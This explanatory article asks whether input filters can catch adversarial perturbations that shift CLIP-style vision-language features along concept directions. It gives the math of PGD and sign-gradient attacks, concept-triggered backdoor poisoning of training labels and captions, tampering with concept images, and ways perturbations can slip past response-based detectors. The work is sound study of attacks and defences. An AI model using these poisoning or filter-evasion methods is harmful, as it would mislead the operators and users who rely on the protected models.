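# Can input filters detect adversarial perturbations that act through feature-space directions?

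## What a vision-language classifier computes and what an input filter sees

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image classifiers are vulnerable to such changes. Vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, have the same weakness. These models represent each image as a long list of numbers, and certain directions in the space of those numbers correspond to properties a person could name, such as stripes or water. An attacker can choose a perturbation that shifts an image's numbers along one of these directions. For example, shifting a photograph of a horse along the stripes direction can make the model answer "zebra", even though the photograph still looks like a horse to a person.

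An input filter is any check that an operator runs on an input before using the model's answer to it. Whether a filter can detect a perturbation that acts through feature-space directions depends on what data the filter checks. It also depends on the attack, because people use the same name for several quite different procedures.

### From image to class label

The usual model in this field is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. The developers trained both on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. In each training step, the model received a batch of N images and their N captions and predicted which N of the N × N possible pairs were true.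 Training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of false pairs apart.

A model with this skill can sort photographs into classes that it was never specifically trained on. This is zero-shot classification, and it runs as follows:

1. The user writes one prompt for each class, for example "A photo of a horse."
2. The text encoder g turns the prompt p_k of each class k into a vector. Dividing the vector by its own length gives the text embedding t_k = g(p_k) / ‖g(p_k)‖.
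3. The image encoder f does the same for the image x and gives the image embedding v(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖.
4. The product s_k = v(x) · t_k is the cosine similarity of image and prompt. It would be 1 if the two vectors pointed the same way and 0 if they stood at right angles.
5. A number ρ, the logit scale, multiplies every similarity: ℓ_k = ρ s_k.
6. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, P(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j), and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

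The logit scale matters a good deal here. CLIP learns it during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. Some papers, such as *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), write 100 into the formula. Others, such as *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), divide by a temperature τ; a τ of 0.01 is equivalent to a scale of 100.

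Take a photograph of a horse and three classes, with invented similarities:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Score at scale 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.28 | 28 | 93.6% |
| zebra | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% |
| donkey | 0.24 | 24 | 1.7% |

The similarities in the example are low but realistic. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean scaled similarity of 30.48 between image and text in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30 if the scale is 100. Without the scale, the three probabilities in the example would be 34%, 33% and 33%, but with it, a lead of 0.03 makes "horse" twenty times as probable as "zebra". This lead is called the margin, and it equals the similarity to the correct class minus the similarity to the best wrong one. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*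 (2025) explains that an attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero, which in the example means reducing it by more than 0.03.

### Feature space, concept directions and the perturbation budget

Feature space is the space of vectors by which a model represents images, either in its internal layers or in the final embedding v(x). A concept direction is a vector c in that space along which a human-nameable property grows stronger. The "linear representation hypothesis" is the empirical claim that such directions exist. One way to test a candidate direction is to intervene on the model's activations. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) takes the internal activations for an image that contains concept A, replaces the component along A's vector with one along B's vector, and checks whether the model now reports B.

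The formulas above show why moving an image embedding along a concept direction can change the predicted class. Radford and colleagues point out that the last stage of CLIP is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The lead of "horse" over "zebra" is therefore v(x) · (t_horse − t_zebra). Suppose the unit vector for "striped", c, agrees more with the zebra prompt than with the horse prompt, so that c · (t_zebra − t_horse) = 0.2. Moving the image embedding a distance α along c then reduces the lead by 0.2α, ignoring the slight rescaling that returns the vector to length one. A move of 0.15 reduces the lead of 0.03 to zero, and a move of 0.3 puts "zebra" ahead by 0.03, with roughly the probability that "horse" had before. Moving the embedding any distance along a direction that favours neither prompt would leave the lead unchanged.

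Somebody who merely submits images cannot reach into the activations and has to produce the shift through the pixels. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the altered image is

x̃ = clip(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation, the clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1, and the second condition means that no single value changes by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, put the task in this form: they search for a δ within the budget whose effect on the activations points the same way as a given vector. Their purpose is protective, namely to keep models from disclosing the age, gender or race of people in photographs, but the mathematics does not depend on the purpose. A pixel change computed to move an image's features along a chosen direction is, for short, a direction perturbation.

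Typical budgets are small. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, attack their models with an ε of 0.03 or 0.04, which is about 8 or 10 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Such small changes suffice because the attacker can adjust so many values. The best CLIP model of 2021 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours, which gives 338,688 values, and each of them can contribute a little to the same shift.

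### Three attacks with one name

"Concept attack" can refer to a perturbation that acts through a feature-space direction, a backdoor triggered by an ordinary concept, or a newly generated image. The three differ in what the attacker must control and what reaches the filter.

An attacker using a direction perturbation changes only the input, not the model's training data or weights. Knowing the weights still helps a great deal, because the attacker can then calculate how each pixel influences the features. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) describe a similar attack that moves an image's embedding towards that of a chosen text, rather than towards a property. They minimise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), g(y)), where y can be any text. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) uses the sentence "a man in a prison cell" as an example. Zhang, Jha and colleagues consider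 four levels of access: full knowledge of the encoder; no access to it, but similar public encoders to practise on; the ability to send queries and read the embeddings that come back; and a mixture of practice and queries. For models that generate text, the attacker in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) needs even less, working with the vision encoder alone and ignoring the language model behind it.

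Here the filter receives x + δ but not x, so it cannot find δ by subtraction. It has to judge whether the altered image's pixels look unnatural, or whether the features the model computes from it do.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Older backdoors use a patch or a faint pattern that the attacker adds to the image. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept trigger, which is an ordinary property of the scene, so a genuine, unaltered image can activate the backdoor. The attacker scores every training image for a concept such as water, takes the highest-scoring images (1% of the set in the main experiments) and replaces their labels with a target class, leaving the pixels unchanged. A classifier trained on the resulting set behaves normally on most images but labels a duck on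 conspicuous water a "boat". The attacker needs control over the labels and the training process, but doesn't need to be present when the model is used, because anybody's photograph of a lake can set off the backdoor.

The model attacked in this work differs from the zero-shot classifier described earlier. Hu and colleagues attach a trained classification layer to CLIP's image encoder and then train both further, so the class scores no longer come from text prompts. Others who cite this work as evidence about CLIP often omit this detail.

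*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that write captions and answer questions. When a training image shows the chosen concept strongly enough, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into its training text. The paper also describes a variant that suppresses selected concept activations during training, after which the model writes "dog" for "cat" even though the poisoned training set contained no cats. Both variants require access to the training data and the training pipeline. In all of these cases, the filter receives an unaltered photograph, so there is no perturbation in the pixels to detect.

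The generated image is the attack that Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, propose. Here a concept is a whole family of pictures, for instance one particular corgi in any pose and against any background. The attacker fits a generative model to a handful of photographs of the dog and then draws new pictures from the distribution

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x),

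in which p_dis is high for pictures that still show the corgi and p_vic is high for pictures that the victim classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. Samples that fail to deceive the classifier go in the bin. If the family shrinks to a single photograph, the formula becomes that of an attack on one image, with p_dis penalising distance from it. The attacker controls the entire input and, in the setting that the authors analyse, can compute with the victim classifier, but does not interfere with its training. The filter receives a complete new picture with no original behind it and no budget that limits it. A check for small perturbations is looking for the wrong thing here. A check for the marks of image generators might work, but it would also flag every harmless generated picture. Heavy editing of an existing photograph raises much the same difficulty.

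### Pixel checks and response checks

A pixel check examines only the image. It looks for visible patterns or statistical oddities such as unnatural noise, and it can run without the model it protects. A response check lets a model process the image first and then examines the resulting features, similarities or predictions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector is a response check. It compares the image with general prompts unrelated to the classes and repeats this for slightly shifted or blurred copies. It then condenses the similarities into 43 numbers and feeds them to a small network that outputs a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector flags the image.

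Pixel checks and response checks look alike to the operator, because each takes an image and returns a score before anybody acts on the model's answer. People therefore call both "input filters", but whether a filter can detect these perturbations depends on which kind is meant. Shen and colleagues write that their trigger is "invisible to input-based defenses". The defence they tested is an autoencoder, which rebuilds the image to remove pixel-level tampering. Their claim is nearly true by definition for pixel checks, but extending it to response checks would require further tests. Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor against several kinds of defence. One method shrinks and pads the image, and it is the only one that works on the pixels alone. Another, SCALE-UP, amplifies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction holds, and others repair the model itself.

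A direction perturbation leaves evidence that both pixel checks and response checks can examine, because δ changes the pixels and shifts the features. A concept trigger leaves no perturbation in the pixels for a pixel check to find. A response check can still examine the features, but if they come from the backdoored model, the check relies on a model that the attacker helped build. An operator could take the features from a separate, clean model instead, if one is available.

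Another mismatch is that Vashagh and Razavi-Far test their detector with attacks that maximise classification error. These attacks move the features away from the correct class in any direction, rather than along one that somebody has picked and named. Such results bear on direction perturbations by a fairly close analogy, but they do not replace a test on those perturbations.

The positions in the debate are these:

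- The pixels give the attack away, because a perturbation strong enough to move the features also disturbs the image's own statistics.
- Attacks on concepts leave nothing for an input check to find, because they work through meaning and the image remains an ordinary image.
- The trace lies in how the model responds; *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), for example, describes attacked images whose features all drift in one dominant direction when the image undergoes transformations, while those of clean images scatter.

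### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. It matters most for backdoors, because a drop would make the model's owner suspicious. A success rate needs to be compared with how often an untouched model would give the same answer. In one series of experiments, Hu and colleagues use "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target class, and an untouched model would presumably classify many of the attacked images as "airplane" too.

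The most common measure of the detector's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine attacked-clean pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

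An operator has to set a threshold, but the AUC does not depend on any particular one. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector in the example catches two of the three attacked images and flags no clean ones. At 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one clean image in three, which is its false-alarm rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore also report, for some versions of their detector, the share of attacked images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their simplest version has an AUC of 94.7% but catches only 74.1% of attacked images at that rate.

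## How concept directions are found and how reliable they are

The horse and zebra example started from a given unit vector c for "striped". In practice, such a vector has to be estimated, and the result depends on the example images, the comparison images and the method. Errors in c affect both an attacker who uses it to aim a perturbation and a defender who uses it to monitor the concept.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

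The standard method comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They call the vector a concept activation vector, or CAV, and obtain it as follows:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. The model processes both sets, and the user records its activations a(x) at one layer.
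3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations.
4. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images and scaled to length one, is the concept vector c.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept matters to a class. If h_k is the function that turns the layer's activations into the score for class k, the sensitivity of that class to the concept is the directional derivative

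S_k(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · c,

which is the rate at which the score for k rises as the activations move a short way along c. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of images of class k for which S_k(x) is positive. A score near 1 for "zebra" and "striped" means that adding stripes would raise the zebra score for almost every zebra picture. Because the score uses only the sign of S_k, a very weak effect counts as much as a strong one.

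Any two sets of images yield some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one network, this test removed a spurious result that "dotted" was important for zebras. Passing the test does not guarantee that the vector represents only the named concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs showed many suits and ties.

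### Classifier weights and differences of means

A classifier's weights are fitted to separate two sets of points, not to describe how they differ. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that the weights also respond to "distractors", which are variations in the activations unrelated to the concept. Their alternative, PatternCAV, uses regression to predict the activations from the label rather than the label from the activations. With two labels, the solution is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the others.

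*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes a concept's direction as the direction from the mean of all the images together to the mean of the concept images. The method builds on work on superposition, the idea that networks store many features along nearly perpendicular directions. FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than training a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier usually used to find concept directions.

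To see how these methods behave, suppose feature space has two dimensions, with stripes measured on the horizontal axis and grass on the vertical axis. The user has four pictures of striped animals in a meadow and can compare them with either outdoor or indoor photographs.

| Set | Points (stripes, grass) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: striped animals | (4, 2), (4, 3), (6, 3), (6, 4) | (5, 3) |
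| Comparison A: outdoor photographs | (0, 2), (0, 3), (2, 3), (2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Comparison B: indoor photographs | (0, −1), (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

With the outdoor photographs, the difference of means is (5, 3) − (1, 3) = (4, 0), which points entirely along the stripes axis. With the indoor photographs, it is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one. The concept images are the same, but the vector has turned 37 degrees and now has a large grass component, and the user would still label it "striped".

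A classifier's direction can change even more than the difference of means. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the sets. Stripes and grass rise together within each set, so the discriminant uses one to correct for the other. With the outdoor photographs it points along (1, −1), which is more stripes and less grass, and with the indoor ones along (1, 2), which is mostly grass. The two directions are 108 degrees apart, yet each separates its two sets perfectly.

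The TCAV score can change from 0 to 1 as a result. Suppose the score for "cow" falls slightly with stripes and rises strongly with grass, giving it a gradient of (−0.1, 1) for every image. With the outdoor photographs, the difference of means gives a sensitivity of −0.1 and a TCAV score of 0. With the indoor photographs, the sensitivity is −0.08 + 0.6 = 0.52 and the TCAV score is 1. Repeating the test with fresh indoor photographs would not reveal the mistake, because every run would have the same bias and the scores would agree.

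Pahde and colleagues tested their method on networks for which they knew the true concept direction. They printed timestamps on some skin-lesion photographs, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part. The difference in activations between paired images with and without the concept gives the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the SVM's vector. However, the SVM's vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

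They conclude that the right method depends on the task. Sensitivity tests need an accurate direction, but a classifier may work better for detecting whether a concept is present. This suggests that an attacker who wants to add stripes should use the difference of means, while a defender who wants to recognise them should use classifier weights. By the same reasoning, the backdoor attacker described earlier should also use classifier weights, because ranking training images by how much water they show requires recognising a concept.

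### Directions from text

With CLIP, a user can get concept vectors from the text encoder without collecting any images. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues insert the concept into templates such as "a photo of {}", encode each sentence and average the vectors. They extend the method to vision models that have no text encoder by training a linear layer on pairs of embeddings of the same ImageNet images. The layer maps the other model's features into CLIP's space, where they can be compared with any text. After that, adding a concept only requires encoding a few sentences.

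The text vector needs a correction before it can serve as a direction for images. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones (the modality gap), which helps to explain the low similarities in the horse example. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of several captions that mention the concept, normalises the result, and then mean-centres both the image and the concept embeddings. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the two centred vectors, which can be negative. Because the mean is computed from a chosen collection of embeddings, text directions still depend partly on a comparison set.

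Text can also describe parts of the image encoder. In CLIP models built as transformers, the image embedding is largely a sum of contributions from attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the picture. Text-based decomposition searches for a short list of descriptions whose embeddings account for most of the variation in one head's contribution. For example, a head whose list is mostly colour words would count as a colour head, and the embeddings of those descriptions would serve as its concept directions.

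A classifier with a concept bottleneck layer first scores an image for each concept on a list, then uses a linear layer to compute class scores from those concept scores alone. Moayeri and colleagues built one from text directions for 28 attributes, without using any attribute labels in training. It classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attributes. The concept scores were only moderately good at predicting whether an attribute was present, with an AUC of 0.8. Since they still classified images almost as well as the true attributes did, they seem to carry information about the class beyond the attributes they are named for.

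A bottleneck suits a response check because a perturbation cannot change the model's answer without changing at least one concept score. But a score labelled "striped" may rise for reasons other than stripes, so the defender would detect a change without necessarily knowing what had changed. Intervening on a single concept is difficult for a similar reason. Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept from an embedding may also change the strength of others.

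### The concept vector as a random vector

If the user had drawn different images, the concept vector would have come out differently. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, make this precise by treating the vector as random. Let the activations of the non-concept images have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of the concept images mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, with n₁ and n₂ images in the two sets. For the PatternCAV w,

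E[w] = μ₂ − μ₁ and Cov(w) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂.

The FastCAV is the same vector multiplied by n₁/(n₁ + n₂), or by one half when the sets are of equal size, so the two methods always give the same direction and have the same accuracy as classifiers. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, also approaches this direction when the sets are of equal size and the penalty is large. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, FastCAV matches Fisher's discriminant if both sets are Gaussian and their activations vary equally in all directions, and it also matches the SVM under further assumptions about high-dimensional spaces. The activations for stripes and grass in the example don't vary equally in all directions, which is why Fisher's discriminant pointed in a different direction.

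The two formulas describe two kinds of unreliability. The covariance describes sampling noise, which shrinks as the sets grow. If the four-point sets in the example represent the spread of much larger populations, the grass component of the difference of means has a standard deviation of 0.5 with four images in each set and 0.1 with a hundred. For a vector of length 4, these correspond to angles of about 7 degrees and between 1 and 2 degrees. The mean μ₂ − μ₁ does not depend on the number of images. Comparing with indoor photographs gives a vector 37 degrees from pure stripes, and adding more indoor photographs makes that vector more stable without reducing the error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) similarly finds that using more concept images generally steadies the direction, but that a large set may still represent the concept badly.

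Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much the vectors change with the choice of random images. They kept 60 concept images fixed, drew 30 different sets of 60 random ImageNet images and compared the resulting vectors. In a large vision transformer with CLIP pre-training, the mean cosine similarity across concepts and layers was 0.603 for FastCAV and 0.249 for the SVM, which corresponds to angles of about 53 and 76 degrees. Part of the SVM's variation comes from randomness in its training, which would produce slightly different weights even on identical images. Both similarities are far above the near-zero value expected for unrelated vectors in a space of this size, so the vectors share a common component.

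This does not show in the classifiers' accuracy, which was 0.87 for FastCAV and 0.86 for the SVM. With 120 images and an average of about 282,000 dimensions, many boundaries separate the two sets about equally well. The average similarity between a FastCAV vector and an SVM vector was 0.858, so the choice of random images apparently mattered more in this model than the choice of method.

Schnoor and colleagues also present an attack on TCAV scores. For each class, the attacker picks a sign s_k that the sensitivities should avoid, then looks for a vector w that minimises the number of examples x in those classes for which s_k(x · w) is positive. A smooth function replaces the count so that ordinary optimisation methods can be used. On ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, two different choices of signs for three classes shifted the distributions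 of the sensitivities. These results are shown as histograms, without success rates. Schnoor and colleagues use the attack to illustrate how strongly a concept vector depends on the non-concept examples, but they define the objective in terms of w and do not explain how an attacker would find images that produce the desired w. The formula for the mean supports the claim about non-concept examples better than the attack does.

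### Tampering with the concept images

The images that define the concept are open to attack too. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, a workshop paper of 2023 that first appeared in 2021, alter each concept image x_i by a perturbation δ_i that brings its activations as close as possible to a chosen point μ:

δ_i = argmin ‖a(x_i + δ) − μ‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack uses an ε of 8/255, within the range of budgets common in attacks on classifiers. To make a concept meaningless, the attacker sets μ to the mean activation of 1,000 unrelated images. In the two-dimensional example, this would move the striped animals towards the comparison images until the difference of means was close to zero and its direction arbitrary. To replace one concept with another, the attacker sets μ to the other concept's mean.

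Both versions of the attack worked on InceptionV1, an older ImageNet classifier. After the attack, "scaly" appeared much less important for the snake classes, and "corgi", "dumbbell" and "bubbly" all appeared important for recognising honeycombs. Brown and Kvinge repeated each test with 70 sets of random comparison images, so the result does not depend on any one set. The effect's strength varied by class and layer; for "green snake", it was marginal at one layer and large at the next. Perturbations computed on InceptionV1 also hid the link between stripes and zebras in two other architectures, except in one block of a vision transformer. Adding random noise to the concept images also changed the scores, which suggests that careless image collection could do some of the same damage without an attacker.

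This attack changes the reference images, unlike a direction perturbation. A defender who builds concept vectors from public image collections would be vulnerable, because tampering with a few dozen images could affect every later check. Directions derived from text avoid that particular risk.

### What an attacker and a defender inherit

An attacker who moves an image along an estimated concept vector also adds any other concepts mixed into that vector. Moving a distance of 0.5 along (0.8, 0.6) adds 0.4 units of stripes and 0.3 of grass. The attack may still succeed if the whole vector favours the target class, but this would not show that the model responded to stripes, because the grass could have changed its answer. For evidence that the model responded to stripes, an experimenter would need to repeat the attack with vectors from several comparison sets, or with the suspected extra concept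 removed from the vector. The same caution applies to steering vectors, which users add to a generative model's activations to change its behaviour.

An impure concept vector causes both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a response check monitors the "striped" reading a(x) · c with c = (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is stripes and the second is grass. Two extra units of grass in an unaltered photograph raise the reading by 1.2. An attacker who moves an image along (0.6, −0.8) adds 0.6 units of stripes per unit of distance but leaves the reading unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A defender can compute the vector once and keep it fixed so that the same image always gets the same reading, but this doesn't remove the grass component.

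The instability also affects attackers who know which concept the defender monitors but not which images define it. If the attacker's and defender's unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the average for FastCAV vectors in the CLIP-trained transformer, moving one unit along the attacker's vector changes the defender's reading by 0.6. At the SVM's average of 0.25, the reading changes by only 0.25. To catch such attacks, the defender has to lower the detection threshold, which flags more clean images.

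In a small experiment in the appendix to their paper, Kim and colleagues used a one-step attack to make a network classify both a noise image and altered photographs of other things as zebras. The TCAV scores of these images followed a different pattern from those of real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual concept scores for each class and raising an alert when suspicious images depart from them, but they caution that this may not be enough to build a defence on. The experiment did not measure false alarms or include an attacker who tried to imitate the usual scores. A TCAV score is also a share calculated over a set of images, so a filter judging a single image would need to use the underlying sensitivities instead.

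## How a small pixel change moves an image along a concept direction

An attacker who has chosen a concept vector c, with whatever errors it contains, still has to move the image along it by changing pixels. If the model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the attacker has 150,528 values to work with and may change each by at most ε. The task is to

maximise c · v(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

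The dot product c · v(x + δ) measures how far the altered image's embedding extends along the concept direction, the unit vector c. To attack an internal layer instead, the attacker replaces v with that layer's activations a.

### The best change to first order

For small changes, the image encoder behaves almost like a linear function. The Jacobian J is the table of its slopes: each entry gives the rate at which one number in the embedding changes as one pixel value rises. This gives

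v(x + δ) ≈ v(x) + Jδ,

so the projection grows by about

c · Jδ = g · δ = Σ_i g_i δ_i, where g = Jᵀc.

The vector g has one entry for each pixel value, namely the sensitivity of the projection to that value. The attacker can choose each δ_i separately, and the term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε. The best perturbation and the resulting growth are therefore

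δ* = ε · sign(Jᵀc) and ε · Σ_i |g_i|.

The attacker raises or lowers every pixel value by the full budget, even those that contribute little, except where the change would take a value outside the range from 0 to 1. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in neural networks, gives g in a single backward pass. The attacker therefore doesn't need to write out J, which would have 77 million entries for an embedding of 512 numbers.

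Suppose, for illustration, that every entry of g has an absolute value of 0.00001. At this rate, changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 would shift the projection by only 0.00001. But changing all 150,528 values by ε = 4/255 (about 0.0157) shifts it by 0.0157 × 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 0.024. If c is the text embedding of a class prompt, the projection is the image's cosine similarity to that prompt, and at a logit scale of 100 the class's score rises by 2.4. Its probability relative to any class whose score stays the same then rises more than tenfold.

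Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of values rather than with the number of values. The projection changes by about 0.00006, which is 388 times less. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, so a pixel check that measured only the amount of noise would give the same result for both.

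Moving an image along a named concept direction can also take a larger pixel change than a wrong answer requires. In the horse and zebra example, removing the lead of 0.03 required a move of 0.15 along the stripes direction. At the invented sensitivities, this takes an ε of about 25/255, which a person might notice. If the vector t_zebra − t_horse has a length of 0.5, a move of 0.06 in that direction also removes the lead and takes an ε of only about 10/255. An attacker who just wants the answer "zebra" therefore has little reason to use the stripes direction.

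This comparison ignores any movement of the embedding in directions other than c. The perturbation δ* maximises the projection on c without holding the rest of the embedding fixed, and the additional movement may help or hinder the attacker. An experimenter has to measure it too before attributing a changed answer to stripes.

### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the image moves away from x. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

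1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the objective at the current image.
3. Add η · sign(g) to the image, where η is the step size.
4. Return any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the permitted range, and clip all values to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 and keep the most successful image.

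The fourth step is the projection in the method's name, which is unrelated to the projection on c. Taking a single step with η = ε from the original image gives δ* and is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings, with 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts.

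In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to this attack along a fixed direction. Their models score classes with the same formula as CLIP. Each model predicts how strongly an animal shows each of 85 attributes, such as stripes, then compares these predictions with the known values for each class by scaled cosine similarity. It learns from images of 40 "seen" classes and has to recognise 10 "unseen" classes from their attribute lists alone. The attack maximises the mean similarity to the seen classes minus the mean similarity to the unseen ones, which is a projection onto the difference between two average class vectors.

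Five steps lowered one model's accuracy from 84.8% to 3.2% on the seen classes and from 61.1% to 5.9% on the unseen ones. Peng and colleagues obtained these results after rebalancing the scores of the two groups to suit the attacked images as well as possible. A direction that singles out no particular class can evidently ruin a classifier's accuracy, although this one mixes attributes rather than representing a single named concept.

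### Why an attack on class scores is a direction perturbation

Most attacks in the literature on CLIP target the class scores, with no concept in view. They usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, L = −log P(y), where y is the correct class. With the scores ℓ_k = ρ v · t_k from CLIP's classification formula, the loss is

L = −ρ v · t_y + log Σ_k exp(ρ v · t_k),

and its gradient with respect to the image embedding is

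∇L = ρ (Σ_k P(k) t_k − t_y).

This is a weighted sum of the class text vectors minus the vector of the true class. Multiplying it by Jᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, so each step of the attack is the perturbation derived above with ∇L in place of c. The length of ∇L doesn't affect the step, which uses only the signs of the pixel gradient.

With the probabilities from the earlier example (93.6% horse, 4.7% zebra and 1.7% donkey), the gradient is

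∇L = 4.7 (t_zebra − t_horse) + 1.7 (t_donkey − t_horse).

The attack therefore pushes the image mostly from "horse" towards "zebra" and a little towards "donkey". The direction changes from step to step because the probabilities change. If the attacker wants a specific wrong class, the direction is the text vector of that class minus the weighted sum.

This equivalence is a reason to think that standard detection results may also apply to named-concept attacks. Both kinds of attack have the same perturbation budget, use the same optimisation, and move the features through the combined effect of thousands of tiny pixel changes. A detector that responds to a property all such perturbations share, either in the noise or in how the features react to blurring, could plausibly detect both.

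Despite the equivalence, the features can end up in different places. The differences between K class prompts span at most K − 1 dimensions, so with three classes the attack aims within a plane of a space that may have 512 dimensions. The direction for "striped" could be almost perpendicular to that plane, and a detector trained on class attacks might then check the wrong part of feature space. The size of the move may differ as well. A standard attack usually uses all of the allowed pixel change to maximise the error, whereas someone who wants only a slightly higher "striped" reading can stop early and leave a weaker trace.

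An attacker can also change the concepts a model predicts without changing its predicted class. Peng and colleagues do this by maximising the squared difference between the attributes predicted before and after the attack. On unseen animal classes, five steps raised one model's attribute error from 1.60 to 2.21. Ten steps had no further effect, presumably because keeping the class fixed limits how far the attributes can move. Without that constraint, another model's error rose from 2.38 to 3.91. A response check that only looks for suspicious class scores could miss the class-preserving attack.

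An attack can also change the class without changing any yes-or-no concept prediction. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) adapts PGD to do this. At each step, the algorithm finds the concepts whose scores are close to the threshold and cancels or reverses the pixel changes that would push them over it. It sometimes fails to find a solution. Even when it succeeds, the concept scores may have moved, so a defender would do better to monitor the scores than the yes-or-no predictions.

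### What moves inside the model

Early evidence on the internal effect of attacks comes from Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*. They studied five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, all of them older designs than CLIP. They took 50 images from each of eight classes and attacked them towards each of the other seven classes with three gradient-based methods, including PGD. For each attacked image, they subtracted the original activations at a deep layer from the new ones:

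δ̃ = a(x + δ) − a(x).

This latent perturbation grows with depth. In the early layers, the activations of original and attacked images point in similar directions, but by the last layers of two of the networks, their cosine similarity had fallen to almost 0.2 under the stronger attacks.

Mikriukov and colleagues then asked how many directions are needed to describe δ̃. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Depending on the network and attack, between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components accounted for half of the variance, but accounting for 90% took between 7.6% and 58.3%. They conclude that the perturbation consists of "few meaningful directions in the feature space". That description is generous where 90% of the variance takes more than half of the components.

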